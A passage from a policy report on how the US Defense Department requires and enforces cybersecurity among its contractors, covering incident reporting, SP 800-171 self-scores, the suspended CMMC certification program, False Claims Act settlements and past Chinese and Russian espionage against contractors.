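This supports RAND's decision to place SP 800-171 at SL3. The 110 requirements can make a state's attacks slower and more expensive, especially if it relies on stolen passwords and old vulnerabilities. NIST wrote a second document for APTs, probably because it did not expect SP 800-171 to be enough against them.

### An intrusion from discovery to forensics

Suppose a 60-person subcontractor makes actuators for a military aircraft. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 3, its network administrator finds an unfamiliar remote-access program on a server that holds controlled drawings. An intruder installed the program eleven months earlier, but the company has 72 hours from discovery to report it, so the deadline is 9 a.m. on Friday, March 6.

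The clause does not define discovery, which could mean the first automated alert or the moment someone understands that alert. A cautious company would count its reporting deadline from the alert. A company also cannot wait for proof of theft before reporting, because an incident includes actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information.

The company must review its network for evidence that the intruder reached covered defense information, and identify the affected computers, data and user accounts. It must also check other systems on the network that the intruder may have entered. A firm of this size is unlikely to finish in three days, so its first report may well be incomplete.

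To file the report, the company needs a medium assurance certificate, a digital credential approved by the department. If it waits until after an intrusion to get one, it could use up much of the 72 hours on paperwork.

The company reports the incident directly to the department, which assigns it a number. The company gives that number to its customer, who passes it up the chain to the prime contractor. The clause does not require the company to share the details with anyone higher in the chain. This matters because a large customer may also be a competitor, and a supplier might hesitate to tell that customer which of its designs were stolen.

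If the company isolates the intruder's malware, it must send a sample to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). The clause forbids sending the malware to the contracting officer, who would have little use for it and might infect another network by opening it.

The company must also preserve complete copies, called images, of the affected systems for investigators to examine, along with relevant records of network traffic. It must keep them for at least 90 days after it submits the report, so if it reports on March 6, it must keep them until at least June 4. The owner will probably want to wipe the server and restart production, but the company has to copy the server first because wiping it would destroy the evidence.

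During those 90 days, the department can request the images or decline them. It can also demand access to further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis, and the clause sets no other explicit limit on that access. For cleared contractors, however, the U.S. Code allows access only to determine what department information, if any, the intruder took, as it does for their classified systems. The U.S. Code's *Reporting on cyber incidents with respect to networks and information systems* sets the same limit for "operationally critical contractors", which the department designates as critical sources of transport or logistical support.

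If the department then decides to assess how the theft harms its programs, the contracting officer asks the company for the evidence it has preserved. Investigators may learn a lot about the company's business, so the government must protect any trade secrets it receives, and outside firms that help with the investigation may use the information only for that purpose. If one of those firms breaks this restriction, the company that reported the intrusion can sue it directly.

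The department can share some information with others who may face the same attacker or can help stop it. It can also give information to counterintelligence and law enforcement investigators. A sample from the actuator company might therefore help other suppliers find the same intruder.

### Help from the government

The department's help with unclassified networks is mostly voluntary for contractors. By law, its procedures must let operationally critical contractors ask for help detecting intruders and limiting the damage. The parallel section of the U.S. Code on cleared contractors gives the department access to their equipment for forensics but does not provide for help on request.

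The clause also allows the department to share what it learns from incident reports with companies in its voluntary threat-sharing program under 32 CFR Part 236. DC3 runs the program, in which companies receive warnings about attackers and can report what they have seen. The program was originally for cleared contractors, but in 2024 the department opened it to any contractor with a system that holds covered defense information, including many of the small suppliers least able to buy such intelligence.

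The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, has also offered defense contractors free services. One blocks connections to internet addresses that the agency associates with malicious activity. Another looks for weaknesses in the parts of a company's network visible from the internet.

These services let small firms benefit somewhat from government knowledge of foreign hackers that they could not easily get otherwise. They work best against attackers who reuse tools or addresses already identified. A state can evade them by preparing new tools and addresses for an important target. The clause does not require contractors to enroll, and those that do must still meet the 110 requirements.

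### Who is at fault when a state gets in

Under a rule for contracting officers, formerly at DFARS 204.7302(d), an incident that a contractor reports "must not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" that the contractor failed to provide adequate security or otherwise broke the clause. The contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging the contractor's compliance, and must then consider the incident as one part of an overall assessment.

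Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses the same zero-day to break into two suppliers. The first has implemented all 110 requirements and has no particular reason to think it needs more. It has lost the department's information but has probably not violated the clause. The second never turned on multifactor authentication, so it was already violating the clause before the break-in, whether or not multifactor authentication would have stopped the attack. A court might still consider what caused the loss when deciding how much the second supplier should pay.

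The rule does not distinguish between states and other attackers. A company can benefit from it without proving that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, and such proof would not excuse a missing safeguard. This is sensible because few small firms could confidently identify their attacker.

The protection is limited. The words "by itself" allow the department to investigate after a report and act on any failures it finds. The rule covers only incidents that contractors report, so a company that hides one cannot rely on it. It appears in the policy for contracting officers, not in the clause, and it does not address what a prosecutor or a private plaintiff may argue.

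Contractors have some reason to worry that an incident report could be used against them. The clause treats the report as information created for the Defense Department, which can use it for "any other lawful Government purpose". Nothing in the clause expressly stops the government from relying on the report in a fraud suit against a company that falsely claimed to meet the requirements. A company that knows its security is poor may therefore have the strongest incentive not to report an incident.

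Congress has also protected some contractors from lawsuits over their compliance. The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss a suit against an operationally critical contractor for complying with the reporting law and the cyber clause according to the required procedures. Cleared contractors have similar protection when they comply with their own reporting law. For example, if a commercial partner sued a cleared company for giving the department a server image containing the partner's data, the company could ask the court to dismiss the case.

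The exception is willful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. The plaintiff must also show that the misconduct caused the injury. An honest mistake in a hurried report would fall far short of this standard.

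These laws protect a company for complying, but do not excuse it for failing to secure its network. Neither law covers every firm with CUI. A small manufacturer with no clearance and no designation as operationally critical must file the same report within the same 72 hours, but cannot use either protection. This is likely true of many of the suppliers that can least afford lawyers.

The duty to protect information is therefore mostly a duty to meet the list of 110 requirements. A company that meets all the applicable ones can lose its files to a foreign intelligence service without breaking the contract, but if it leaves one undone, it has failed however hard it tried. The main uncertainty is the duty to add measures when the company reasonably determines that it may need them. After a serious theft, the department could argue that the warning signs were obvious and the company should have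 done more. That argument would be strongest against a contractor that had ignored a specific warning. In other cases, the government bears much of the risk that its list is too weak to stop theft by a state.

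## How compliance is checked and enforced

The cyber clause makes a contractor responsible for 110 security requirements, but the buyer can't tell from a signed contract whether the company has met them. The Defense Department now relies on the scores companies give their own networks, a small number of government assessments, and the threat of a fraud suit against anyone who lies. It had planned to make certification by outside assessors the main check, but suspended that plan in July 2026, four months before the requirement was due to start.

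### How contractors score themselves

A contractor first writes a system security plan, which describes its network and explains how it meets each requirement in SP 800-171. Without this plan, it can't produce a score. The contractor then decides whether it has met each of the 110 requirements.

The score starts at 110. The company subtracts 5 points for each unmet requirement that could let an attacker seriously damage the network or steal CUI, 3 for each with a more confined effect, and 1 for each with a limited or indirect effect. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is -203.

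Suppose the 60-person actuator maker from the previous section finds five gaps.

| Gap | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Staff log in without multifactor authentication | 5 |
| Nobody scans the network for known vulnerabilities | 5 |
| The company does not screen people before giving them access to CUI | 3 |
| Visitors walk around without an escort | 1 |
| Computers do not lock when staff leave them idle | 1 |

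A company that loses 15 points from the maximum of 110 scores 95. Because requirements have different point values, a company that misses twenty 1-point requirements scores 90, which is higher than the 85 scored by a company that misses only five 5-point requirements.

The scoring gives almost no partial credit. For nearly every requirement, a company that has finished 90 percent of the work loses as many points as one that has not started. Multifactor authentication is one of the exceptions. A company that uses it for administrators and remote users, but not for everyone else, loses 3 points instead of 5.

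The company enters its score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a Department of Defense database that contracting officers check. Under rules that took effect in November 2020, the score could be no more than three years old when the department awarded the contract. A company that scored below 110 also had to write a plan for closing its gaps, but SP 800-171 set no explicit deadline for closing them, as the department acknowledged in its 2024 rule on CMMC.

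Those rules did not set a minimum score either. *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a podcast by the compliance vendor Summit 7, calls this the "post any score" era. A company could win a contract with a score of -50 if it reported that score. Prime contractors had to confirm that their subcontractors had scores on file, which is much easier than checking whether the scores were right.

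A truthful low score shows the department which suppliers need help or closer inspection, but a company competing for work has a reason to avoid posting one. A company can also overrate itself by mistake, since a small manufacturer may not have anyone who understands the requirements.

### What government checks found

The department reserved the right to test these scores, and contractors had to give its assessors full access to their facilities, systems and staff. The department's assessment team, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), does most of this testing.

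In 2019 the Defense Department's Inspector General reported that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for protecting CUI, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department started the CMMC certification program in response. The finding shows that companies were breaking rules they had already agreed to follow, but not how many.

By October 2024, DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors. That number is equivalent to about 4 percent of the 8,350 medium and large entities that the department expected to need outside certification, and a smaller share of all companies with CUI. DIBCAC chooses companies because they support critical programs, because of a known threat or incident, or because department leaders ask, so even a full set of its results would be weak evidence about the average supplier. It also typically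 schedules assessments three to six months ahead, so a company may improve its network before the assessors arrive.

The defense contractor Logzone gave itself a nearly perfect score that a department audit found to be wildly inaccurate, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The company settled the resulting fraud allegations in June 2026. One case can't establish how common such errors are, but nobody could have detected this one from the database alone.

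### CMMC's three levels

CMMC kept the existing requirements for most companies and changed how the department would verify compliance. The manager of each defense program chooses the level a contract needs, based on how sensitive the information is. A company must have the required status before it can win the contract.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Planned assessor | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
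| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Less sensitive CUI | 110 | The company itself | Every 3 years |
| 2, certified | Defense-related CUI | 110 | A private assessment organization (C3PAO) | Every 3 years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | DIBCAC | Every 3 years |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still meet the requirements. A Level 2 self-assessment lapses if the company misses an annual affirmation, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*.

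The status applies to a particular computer system, not to the whole company. Under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025), each assessment gets a ten-character identifier that ties it to a system in the department's database. A company can therefore keep its CUI on a small separate network and have only that network assessed. This lowers the cost, but the certificate does not cover computers outside that network.

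#### How a Level 2 assessment works

A NIST assessment guide divides the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 into 320 smaller objectives. Assessors check these objectives by reading the company's documents, interviewing its staff and testing its systems. If a company misses any applicable objective, it has not met the requirement that objective belongs to.

The multifactor authentication requirement has four objectives. The company must identify its administrator accounts, then require a second factor when administrators log in directly at a machine, when they log in over the network, and when ordinary users log in over the network. Suppose the actuator maker does all of this except at one old server, where administrators can log in directly with only a password. In a self-assessment, its manager might reasonably think the company had met the requirement, but an assessor working through the objectives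 would mark it as unmet.

A company that doesn't meet every requirement can get conditional status if it scores at least 88 of 110 points (80 percent). It then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements and pass a second assessment. If it doesn't, the conditional status expires and the department can use its ordinary contract remedies.

The company can postpone only requirements worth one point each, with one exception for encryption, and it must meet a few of the 1-point requirements from the start. The actuator maker's score of 95 is well above the minimum of 88, but the company would still fail because it has no multifactor authentication, vulnerability scans or staff screening. The department was therefore much stricter about the most dangerous gaps than one would guess from the minimum score.

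Private firms carry out most of the planned certifications. The Cyber AB, a private body with a no-cost contract from the department, oversees their accreditation and training, and DIBCAC assesses the security of the firms' own networks. The contractor hires and pays its assessor, much as a company pays its financial auditor, so an assessor with a reputation for leniency could attract more clients. Accreditation is supposed to discourage leniency, but CMMC has not run long enough to show whether it does.

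#### What Level 3 adds

For Level 3, the department selected 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The selected requirements include a security operations center, a response team, searches for hidden intruders, and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

The department left out several measures that would hinder an intruder already inside a company's network, such as requiring two people to approve critical operations or misleading attackers about the network. These measures can be expensive and disrupt daily work, but without them a Level 3 company would be better prepared to find an APT than to operate safely while one was still in its network.

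Government assessors would do this work, which removes the problem of a company paying for its own examination. But this makes DIBCAC a bottleneck, because it also assesses the private assessors' networks and checks contractors' self-scores.

### The rollout and its suspension

The department published its first CMMC rule in September 2020. It received about 750 public comments, many of them about complexity and cost, and then began a review. In November 2021 it announced a simpler version with three levels instead of five, which took almost three more years to become a final rule. The department began putting the requirements into contracts on November 10, 2025, and planned to add the stricter ones in stages.

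| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Certification by private assessors at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Level 3 assessments by DIBCAC | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | CMMC in all contracts it applies to | Suspended |

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended every CMMC phase after Phase 1. The memorandum ordering the suspension was dated July 10 and signed by Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. It also announced a 60-day review by a new CMMC Reform Task Force. Contracting officers had to remove the outside assessment requirements from solicitations as soon as practicable. They had until the next option or scheduled administrative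 change to remove them from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

On September 3 the department made the pause binding on contracting officers through a class deviation. Washington Technology reports that this makes the pause harder to reverse. Companies must still assess themselves, and the department can still send its own assessors to selected companies.

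The suspension may be open to legal challenge. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that the memoranda made a substantive change to a binding rule, which the Administrative Procedure Act allows only after public notice and comment. On this view, if the memoranda were only guidance, they could not suspend the rule at all. The department had spent years taking CMMC through formal rulemaking, yet it stopped the central part of the program with a memorandum.

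#### What companies told the task force

The department asked contractors which security requirements reduced risk, which mainly created paperwork, and what drove their costs. Davies said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that some responses came from associations such as the Cloud Security Alliance, so one response could represent many companies.

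Many of the compliance costs came from meeting the 110 requirements, which the suspension did not change, so support for a pause doesn't establish that certification was the main problem. In October, Federal News Network reported on internal department summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industrial base. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by the compliance services vendor Hive Systems, reports the outlet's finding that respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation, and uncertainty about which information needed protection. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments.

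Late that month, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, some of these would make the current system clearer by giving assessors more consistent guidance, marking CUI better, and better explaining which computer systems need protection. Options that would take longer included accepting evidence from other security frameworks, changing the deadlines for closing certain gaps, and moving to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. The department had not approved any of these options.

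Phase 2 was still suspended on November 18, when small contractors testified before a House subcommittee. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told members that he and the task force had both concluded that clearer CUI marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

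Better marking would improve security as well as reduce costs. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, testified that engineering drawings can't be neatly divided into sensitive and harmless parts, and that suppliers of specialized work such as heat treatment need the technical details. If the government marks too much as CUI, suppliers have to protect material that no foreign intelligence service would want. CMMC assessors check how well a company protects its CUI, so they depend on the government to identify the right information. If it marks too little, they may approve a network while the valuable drawings are stored elsewhere.

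### The argument over outside certification

Davies wrote in the July memorandum that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the department's need to expand the defense industrial base quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). The department said that data, including reports from the Small Business Administration, showed CMMC was pushing innovative companies out of defense work. In September, Davies added that the program should be more dynamic and rely less on assessments of a company at a single point in time.

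The first of these arguments is that the military could lose suppliers. If a small firm with a useful new drone decides that certification isn't worth the trouble, the military loses the drone and gains no security from the firm's absence. This argument's strength depends on whether certification itself drives firms away. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, separates the cost of the assessment from the costs of preparing evidence for it and fixing the network. A company that complied with its existing contracts should already have paid to fix its network. If CMMC would have forced a company to spend that money for the first time, the program was exposing a violation, and the department would be keeping the supplier by tolerating the violation.

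A firm can meet the requirements and still struggle to produce the evidence an assessor wants, especially if it has no security staff. It may also be protecting ordinary information that someone mistakenly marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI). In these cases, certification can add a real burden without improving security much.

The complaint about timing is also partly right. An administrator could misconfigure a network the day after an assessor approves it. The annual affirmation would not necessarily catch the mistake, since the company makes that affirmation without outside help. But self-assessment has the same weakness. Continuous monitoring might be better than a visit every three years, but the department did not replace the visits with monitoring. It left self-assessment as the only check for most companies.

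A more practical reason for delay was the small number of assessors. CSIS reports that by late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. The department expected 135 certifications in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth. To meet the fourth-year figure, each of the 92 organizations would have had to complete about 48 assessments that year, nearly one a week. The department's estimates appear to cover only medium and large companies, so total demand would probably have been higher.

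GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not assessed and documented how it would deal with a shortage of private assessors. Officials said they could grant waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, and suspended certification four months later.

A shortage of assessors is a good reason to phase in certification slowly, perhaps starting with the companies that hold the most valuable designs. It is a weaker reason to stop certification altogether, because firms have little incentive to train assessors for a requirement that may never return.

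#### The case for keeping it

The best argument for independent certification is that the department already tried trusting companies and had evidence that it did not work. In a comment on the proposed rule, MITRE (2024) called in-person independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for making sure that contractors implement the cyber clause. Several government agencies have assessed networks that MITRE runs, so it knows the process from the contractor's side.

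An outside assessor can catch honest mistakes as well as lies. The manager of the actuator company might never notice the old server that accepts a password alone, and would have no reason to question a score of 110. Certification also lets prime contractors give a drawing to a supplier without investigating its network themselves.

In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 78.2 percent of respondents said they were still working toward CMMC certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirement for their subcontractors, while 39.5 percent had not decided. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and companies that answer its survey may well be more committed to certification than those that don't. Still, some primes seem likely to keep asking for certificates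 even while the government does not.

Other defenders of the program also have a stake in it. The Cyber AB told the department that a private, market-based system was the opposite of bureaucracy, but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and interpreting the rules more consistently. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors and so has more reason to complain about costs, wanted the department "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements" (Secureframe, *News Updates 2026*, 2026). EDUCAUSE, the universities' technology association, instead wanted more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026).

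Even independent certification is limited by the requirements it checks. A C3PAO can confirm that a company has met the 110 requirements, but not that it could withstand an attack by a leading intelligence agency. MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* describes a split between experts who would keep the certification model and others who want the government to measure security outcomes. Testers could, for example, attack a contractor's network and record how far they got. This would measure its resistance to a skilled attacker better than a document review, but it would require scarce specialists, and two good teams might get different results on the same network.

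The strongest argument for certification is therefore that it can make sure companies do what they have promised. The department's complaints about cost and marking are reasons to certify fewer companies and define CUI better, but they don't show that self-assessment is reliable, and the department's experience suggests it often isn't.

### How the False Claims Act makes a false statement expensive

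With outside certification suspended, the main deterrent to an inflated score is the False Claims Act, a federal law against knowingly making false claims for government money. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. Honest mistakes do not create liability, but "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can be liable for posting a score that nobody checked.

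Suppose the actuator maker knows it has no multifactor authentication but posts a score of 110. It wins a $2 million contract and sends 20 invoices. Each invoice could count as a separate false claim, because the company asked for payment while hiding that it had broken a term of the contract. If a court found that the government had lost $300,000, the company would owe $900,000 before any penalties.

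That loss would be hard to calculate, because the actuators may have worked perfectly and perhaps no one stole the drawings. The government could argue that it paid for parts and for careful handling of its information, and received only the parts. It would also have to show that the false statement was material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. A defendant might cite the suspension of CMMC as evidence that the department cared little about cybersecurity, but the department kept the requirements and the self-assessments in force. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) concludes that the risk of a False Claims Act case is unchanged, while Ramish and Prince argue that the pause may even increase it.

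A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf (a qui tam action) and receive a share of the money recovered. This gives insiders a reason to report problems that an occasional inspection would miss. For example, a network administrator may know that the company's score is false on the day the company posts it.

The Justice Department started an initiative in 2021 to use the law against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Four settlements illustrate the range.

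| Defendant | Amount | What the case concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Claims for payment despite known failures to meet security requirements |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | False certification of compliance |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | False certification of compliance |
| Logzone | About $500,000 | A nearly perfect self-score that a government audit contradicted |

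These cases settled, so no court decided whether the government could have proved its allegations. In each case the government alleged dishonesty about security, which did not require a theft by hackers. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* makes this point about MORSECORP and Georgia Tech, attributing liability to the false certification whether or not a breach happened.

The ILC case, the most detailed of the four, involved two affiliated aerospace companies that worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists the government's allegations. The government did not identify a cyberattack or data breach. From February 2023 to October 2024, ILC allegedly kept engineering and manufacturing documents with an outside cloud provider without making sure the provider met the required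 security standard. For long periods between 2018 and 2024, it allegedly had no proper system security plans. The government also accused it of failing to implement required measures, carry out plans to fix those gaps, or submit accurate assessments.

According to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), the settlement, announced on November 3, 2026, was the largest of its type so far and followed a whistleblower's suit. Some of the alleged failures involved missing documents and assessments. Such documents matter because without a security plan, neither the company nor the government could easily tell which computers held sensitive files or how the company protected them.

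The law gives a company a stronger reason to be truthful about its security than to be secure. A supplier that posts an honest score of 40 has disclosed its weakness, so if the department awards the contract anyway, it will have trouble arguing later that the supplier deceived it. A supplier that meets all 110 requirements and then loses its designs to a foreign intelligence service has not made a false statement either.

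Fraud cases also come late. The government said that ILC's false claims began in January 2018, but the companies did not settle until almost nine years later. A foreign intelligence service could have copied designs in that time, and a payment to the government would not get them back. If CMMC had been in force throughout, an assessor visiting every three years would have had at least two chances to ask for the missing security plans before the alleged conduct ended in October 2024.

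## How well contractors have held out against foreign intelligence services

Foreign intelligence services have stolen military data from US contractors before and after the current rules took effect. In most of the known hacking cases, the thieves took unclassified information, while the best-known losses of classified information involved people with clearances. Investigators often explain what the thieves took and sometimes how they got in, but rarely publish enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following the rules at the time.

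### Hacking before the current rules

In April 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 fighter. They got in through the networks of contractors working on the aircraft, and the newspaper's sources thought the attacks came from China. The intruders apparently did not reach the most sensitive F-35 data, which was stored on computers with no internet connection.

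#### Su Bin

A criminal case against Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with a home in Canada, later revealed much more about how such thefts work. Su owned a small company that dealt in aircraft cable harnesses. Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, an official Air Force history of the case, describes how Su used his contacts in the aerospace industry to help two Chinese military hackers between 2008 and 2014. They stole files on the C-17 transport aircraft and also targeted the F-22 and F-35 fighters.

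Su could not break into the networks himself. He told the hackers which companies and people to target, and they sent him lists of the files they could reach. According to the Justice Department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), he went through one 1,467-page list and highlighted 146 files and folders for them to take. His selections saved the hackers from downloading and reading everything, and smaller downloads are probably harder for a company to notice. He then translated and assessed some of what they stole.

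The stolen material included a flight test plan for the F-35 that had taken skilled staff nearly 60,000 hours to produce, and a training presentation on the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. SC Magazine's *The long and winding road* lists phishing, third-party risk and unencrypted data among the weaknesses that let the hackers into Boeing, which made the C-17. Prosecutors did not know whose network some of the files came from, because contractors and subcontractors shared files when they worked on the same project. Hackers could therefore steal a design from a supplier even if the prime contractor had secured its own copy.

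The hackers had been inside Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered them, according to a passage from Jim Sciutto's book *Shadow War* that OODA Loop quotes. Their emails later helped prove the case. The Register (2014) reported that the FBI matched a long list of C-17 files in a January 2010 email to the files and folders on Boeing's systems.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the C-17 files the hackers stole. Prosecutors cited the hackers' claim of 85,000, while Kidwell gives more than 630,000. Sciutto's book also gives the larger number and attributes it to the hackers. They were reporting to people who paid for results, so they had a reason to exaggerate. They may also have exaggerated when they described Boeing's network as heavily defended, a description Security Affairs found in the criminal complaint.

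The theft was also hard to value. The government estimated that seven of the stolen C-17 manuals had cost about $1.9 million to write, while Su's expert estimated about $740,000. Neither figure measures what the manuals were worth to China's military. Kidwell writes that much of the stolen information was not classified, sensitive or export-controlled, but that together the files let China reverse engineer many aircraft components and save much of the time and money needed for research, development and testing. A judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison in 2016, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*.

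The case can't show whether the 110 requirements work, because they were introduced two years after Su's arrest. Until then, the Defense Department had only worked with selected companies to protect sensitive information, an effort that began in 2007, according to GAO.

#### The Transportation Command inquiry

The Senate Armed Services Committee instead asked how many intrusions into US Transportation Command's contractors the military knew about. The command depends on private companies to move troops and equipment around the world. Commercial airlines provide more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity.

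The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* identified about 50 intrusions or other cyber events in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats (APTs). The committee attributed all 20 to China, and Transportation Command knew about only two of them.

| How the committee learned of the APT intrusions | Number | Known to the command |
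| --- | --- | --- |
| Its survey of 11 contractors | 11 | 1 |
| Records of the FBI and Defense Department agencies | At least 9 others | 1 |
| Total | At least 20 | 2 |

The individual cases range from theft to possible preparation for sabotage. In 2010 Chinese military hackers stole flight details and passwords for encrypted email from an airline that supports the military in a crisis. In 2012 they got into several systems on a commercial ship working for the command, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*. An intruder in a ship's systems may be collecting information or preparing to disrupt a later deployment, and the victim can't easily tell which.

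The command had included a requirement to report break-ins in its contracts since 2010. More than 80 companies had agreed to it, but by August 2013 they had sent the command only two reports. None of the contractors that the committee asked about the requirement understood it the way the command did. The requirement also covered only networks that held military data at the time of the break-in. An airline that did almost no military work in peacetime could therefore have a Chinese intruder in its scheduling system and not be required to report it.

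Other parts of the government knew about nearly all of the 20 intrusions but did not tell the command. The FBI often could not tell that a hacked company was one of the command's contractors, because nobody had given it a list of them. Defense Department agencies needed the FBI's permission to pass on its information, but they never asked for it for 15 intrusions and other events that the FBI had listed. The committee found no rule that would have stopped them from warning the command.

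The inquiry led to the separate reporting law for operationally critical contractors, which closed part of this gap. FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015) reports that the head of Transportation Command and his likely successor told the committee in July 2015 that the command's cybersecurity had improved. Repeating the committee's count would have tested this much better than asking the commanders.

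In the committee's survey, eight of the 11 companies said they knew of no intrusions, while the other three reported 32 between them, including the 11 by APTs. Some of the eight may not have known how to look for intrusions, which is at least as likely as hackers having left them all alone. The committee warned against treating their answers as proof that nothing had happened.

### Hacking under the cyber clause

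Contractors had until December 31, 2017, to implement the 110 requirements. The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor in January and February of that year. The data included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that could be launched from submarines.

The contractor kept this material on an unclassified network, although officials told the newspaper that the files could count as classified when put together. The officials did not name the company, and the public still does not know how the hackers got in or whether the company had met the deadline. Either the contractor missed the deadline and broke the rules, or it met the deadline and the requirements were too weak for what the network held. In both cases, someone had let a very valuable collection build up on a network protected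 for less sensitive files.

In a joint advisory in February 2022, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Russian state-sponsored hackers had been breaking into the networks of cleared contractors, large and small, since at least January 2020. In some cases the hackers kept their access for at least six months. They took sensitive but unclassified material, including export-controlled technology and company email.

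Many of the attackers' methods were ordinary, such as sending deceptive emails, guessing common passwords across many accounts, and using known flaws that companies had not fixed. SP 800-171 addresses all of these weaknesses, with requirements that include multifactor authentication and the prompt repair of known flaws. A company that had fully implemented these requirements would at least have been a harder target. The advisory is the best public evidence that states often succeed without their most advanced tools.

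Another joint advisory, in October 2022, concerned a single defense company. CISA found that several APT groups had probably been in the company's network, some for a long time. At least one had access to the email server by January 2021, and CISA's response did not begin until that November. Investigators could not determine how the hackers first got in, so it is unclear which requirement, if any, would have blocked them.

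### Spies and leakers with clearances

Chi Mak was an engineer with a Secret clearance at Power Paragon, a California company that worked on electrical systems for Navy ships. The FBI arrested him in 2005 after his brother prepared to carry an encrypted disk of technical data to China. Agents had found torn-up lists in Mak's trash, written in Chinese, of naval technologies he was supposed to collect information about. A jury convicted him in 2007 of conspiring to break export control laws and of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

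The material on the disk was export-controlled but not classified. Mak had access to it through his job, so the clearance process and the company's locks and safes did not stop him. Background investigators had wrongly concluded that the government could trust him with secrets. His case also shows a limit of treating classified and unclassified work separately. The government had vetted him to protect classified information, but China also wanted the unclassified engineering.

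In 2013, while Edward Snowden was working for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, he gave journalists a large number of Top Secret files. No public evidence shows that he was working for a foreign intelligence service when he took them. He copied the files from the agency's network, not Booz Allen's, so the case shows little about how well the company protected its own computers. It does show how risky it is to give one contractor employee wide access.

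A private company carried out Snowden's most recent background reinvestigation, in 2011. The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which then oversaw most such investigations, told a Senate hearing in June 2013 that the reinvestigation may have had problems. Even a perfect investigation might have missed him, because investigators look at a person's past and Snowden may not yet have decided to leak anything.

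The government later tried to fix this by adding automated checks between investigations and, in 2016, requiring cleared contractors to set up insider threat programs. Such a program might have caught Mak if his employer had connected his foreign contacts with what he was copying. Booz Allen would have had less chance of catching Snowden, because the signs of his unusual downloading were on the agency's computers. When a contractor's employees work at government sites, its insider threat program depends on the agency sharing what it sees.

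Both men had passed the government's vetting, so the clearance process failed even though their employers had used it. But two famous cases can't show how often it fails, because nobody knows how many other people it has kept out or how many spies inside contractors have never been caught.

### Attempts on cleared companies up to 2026

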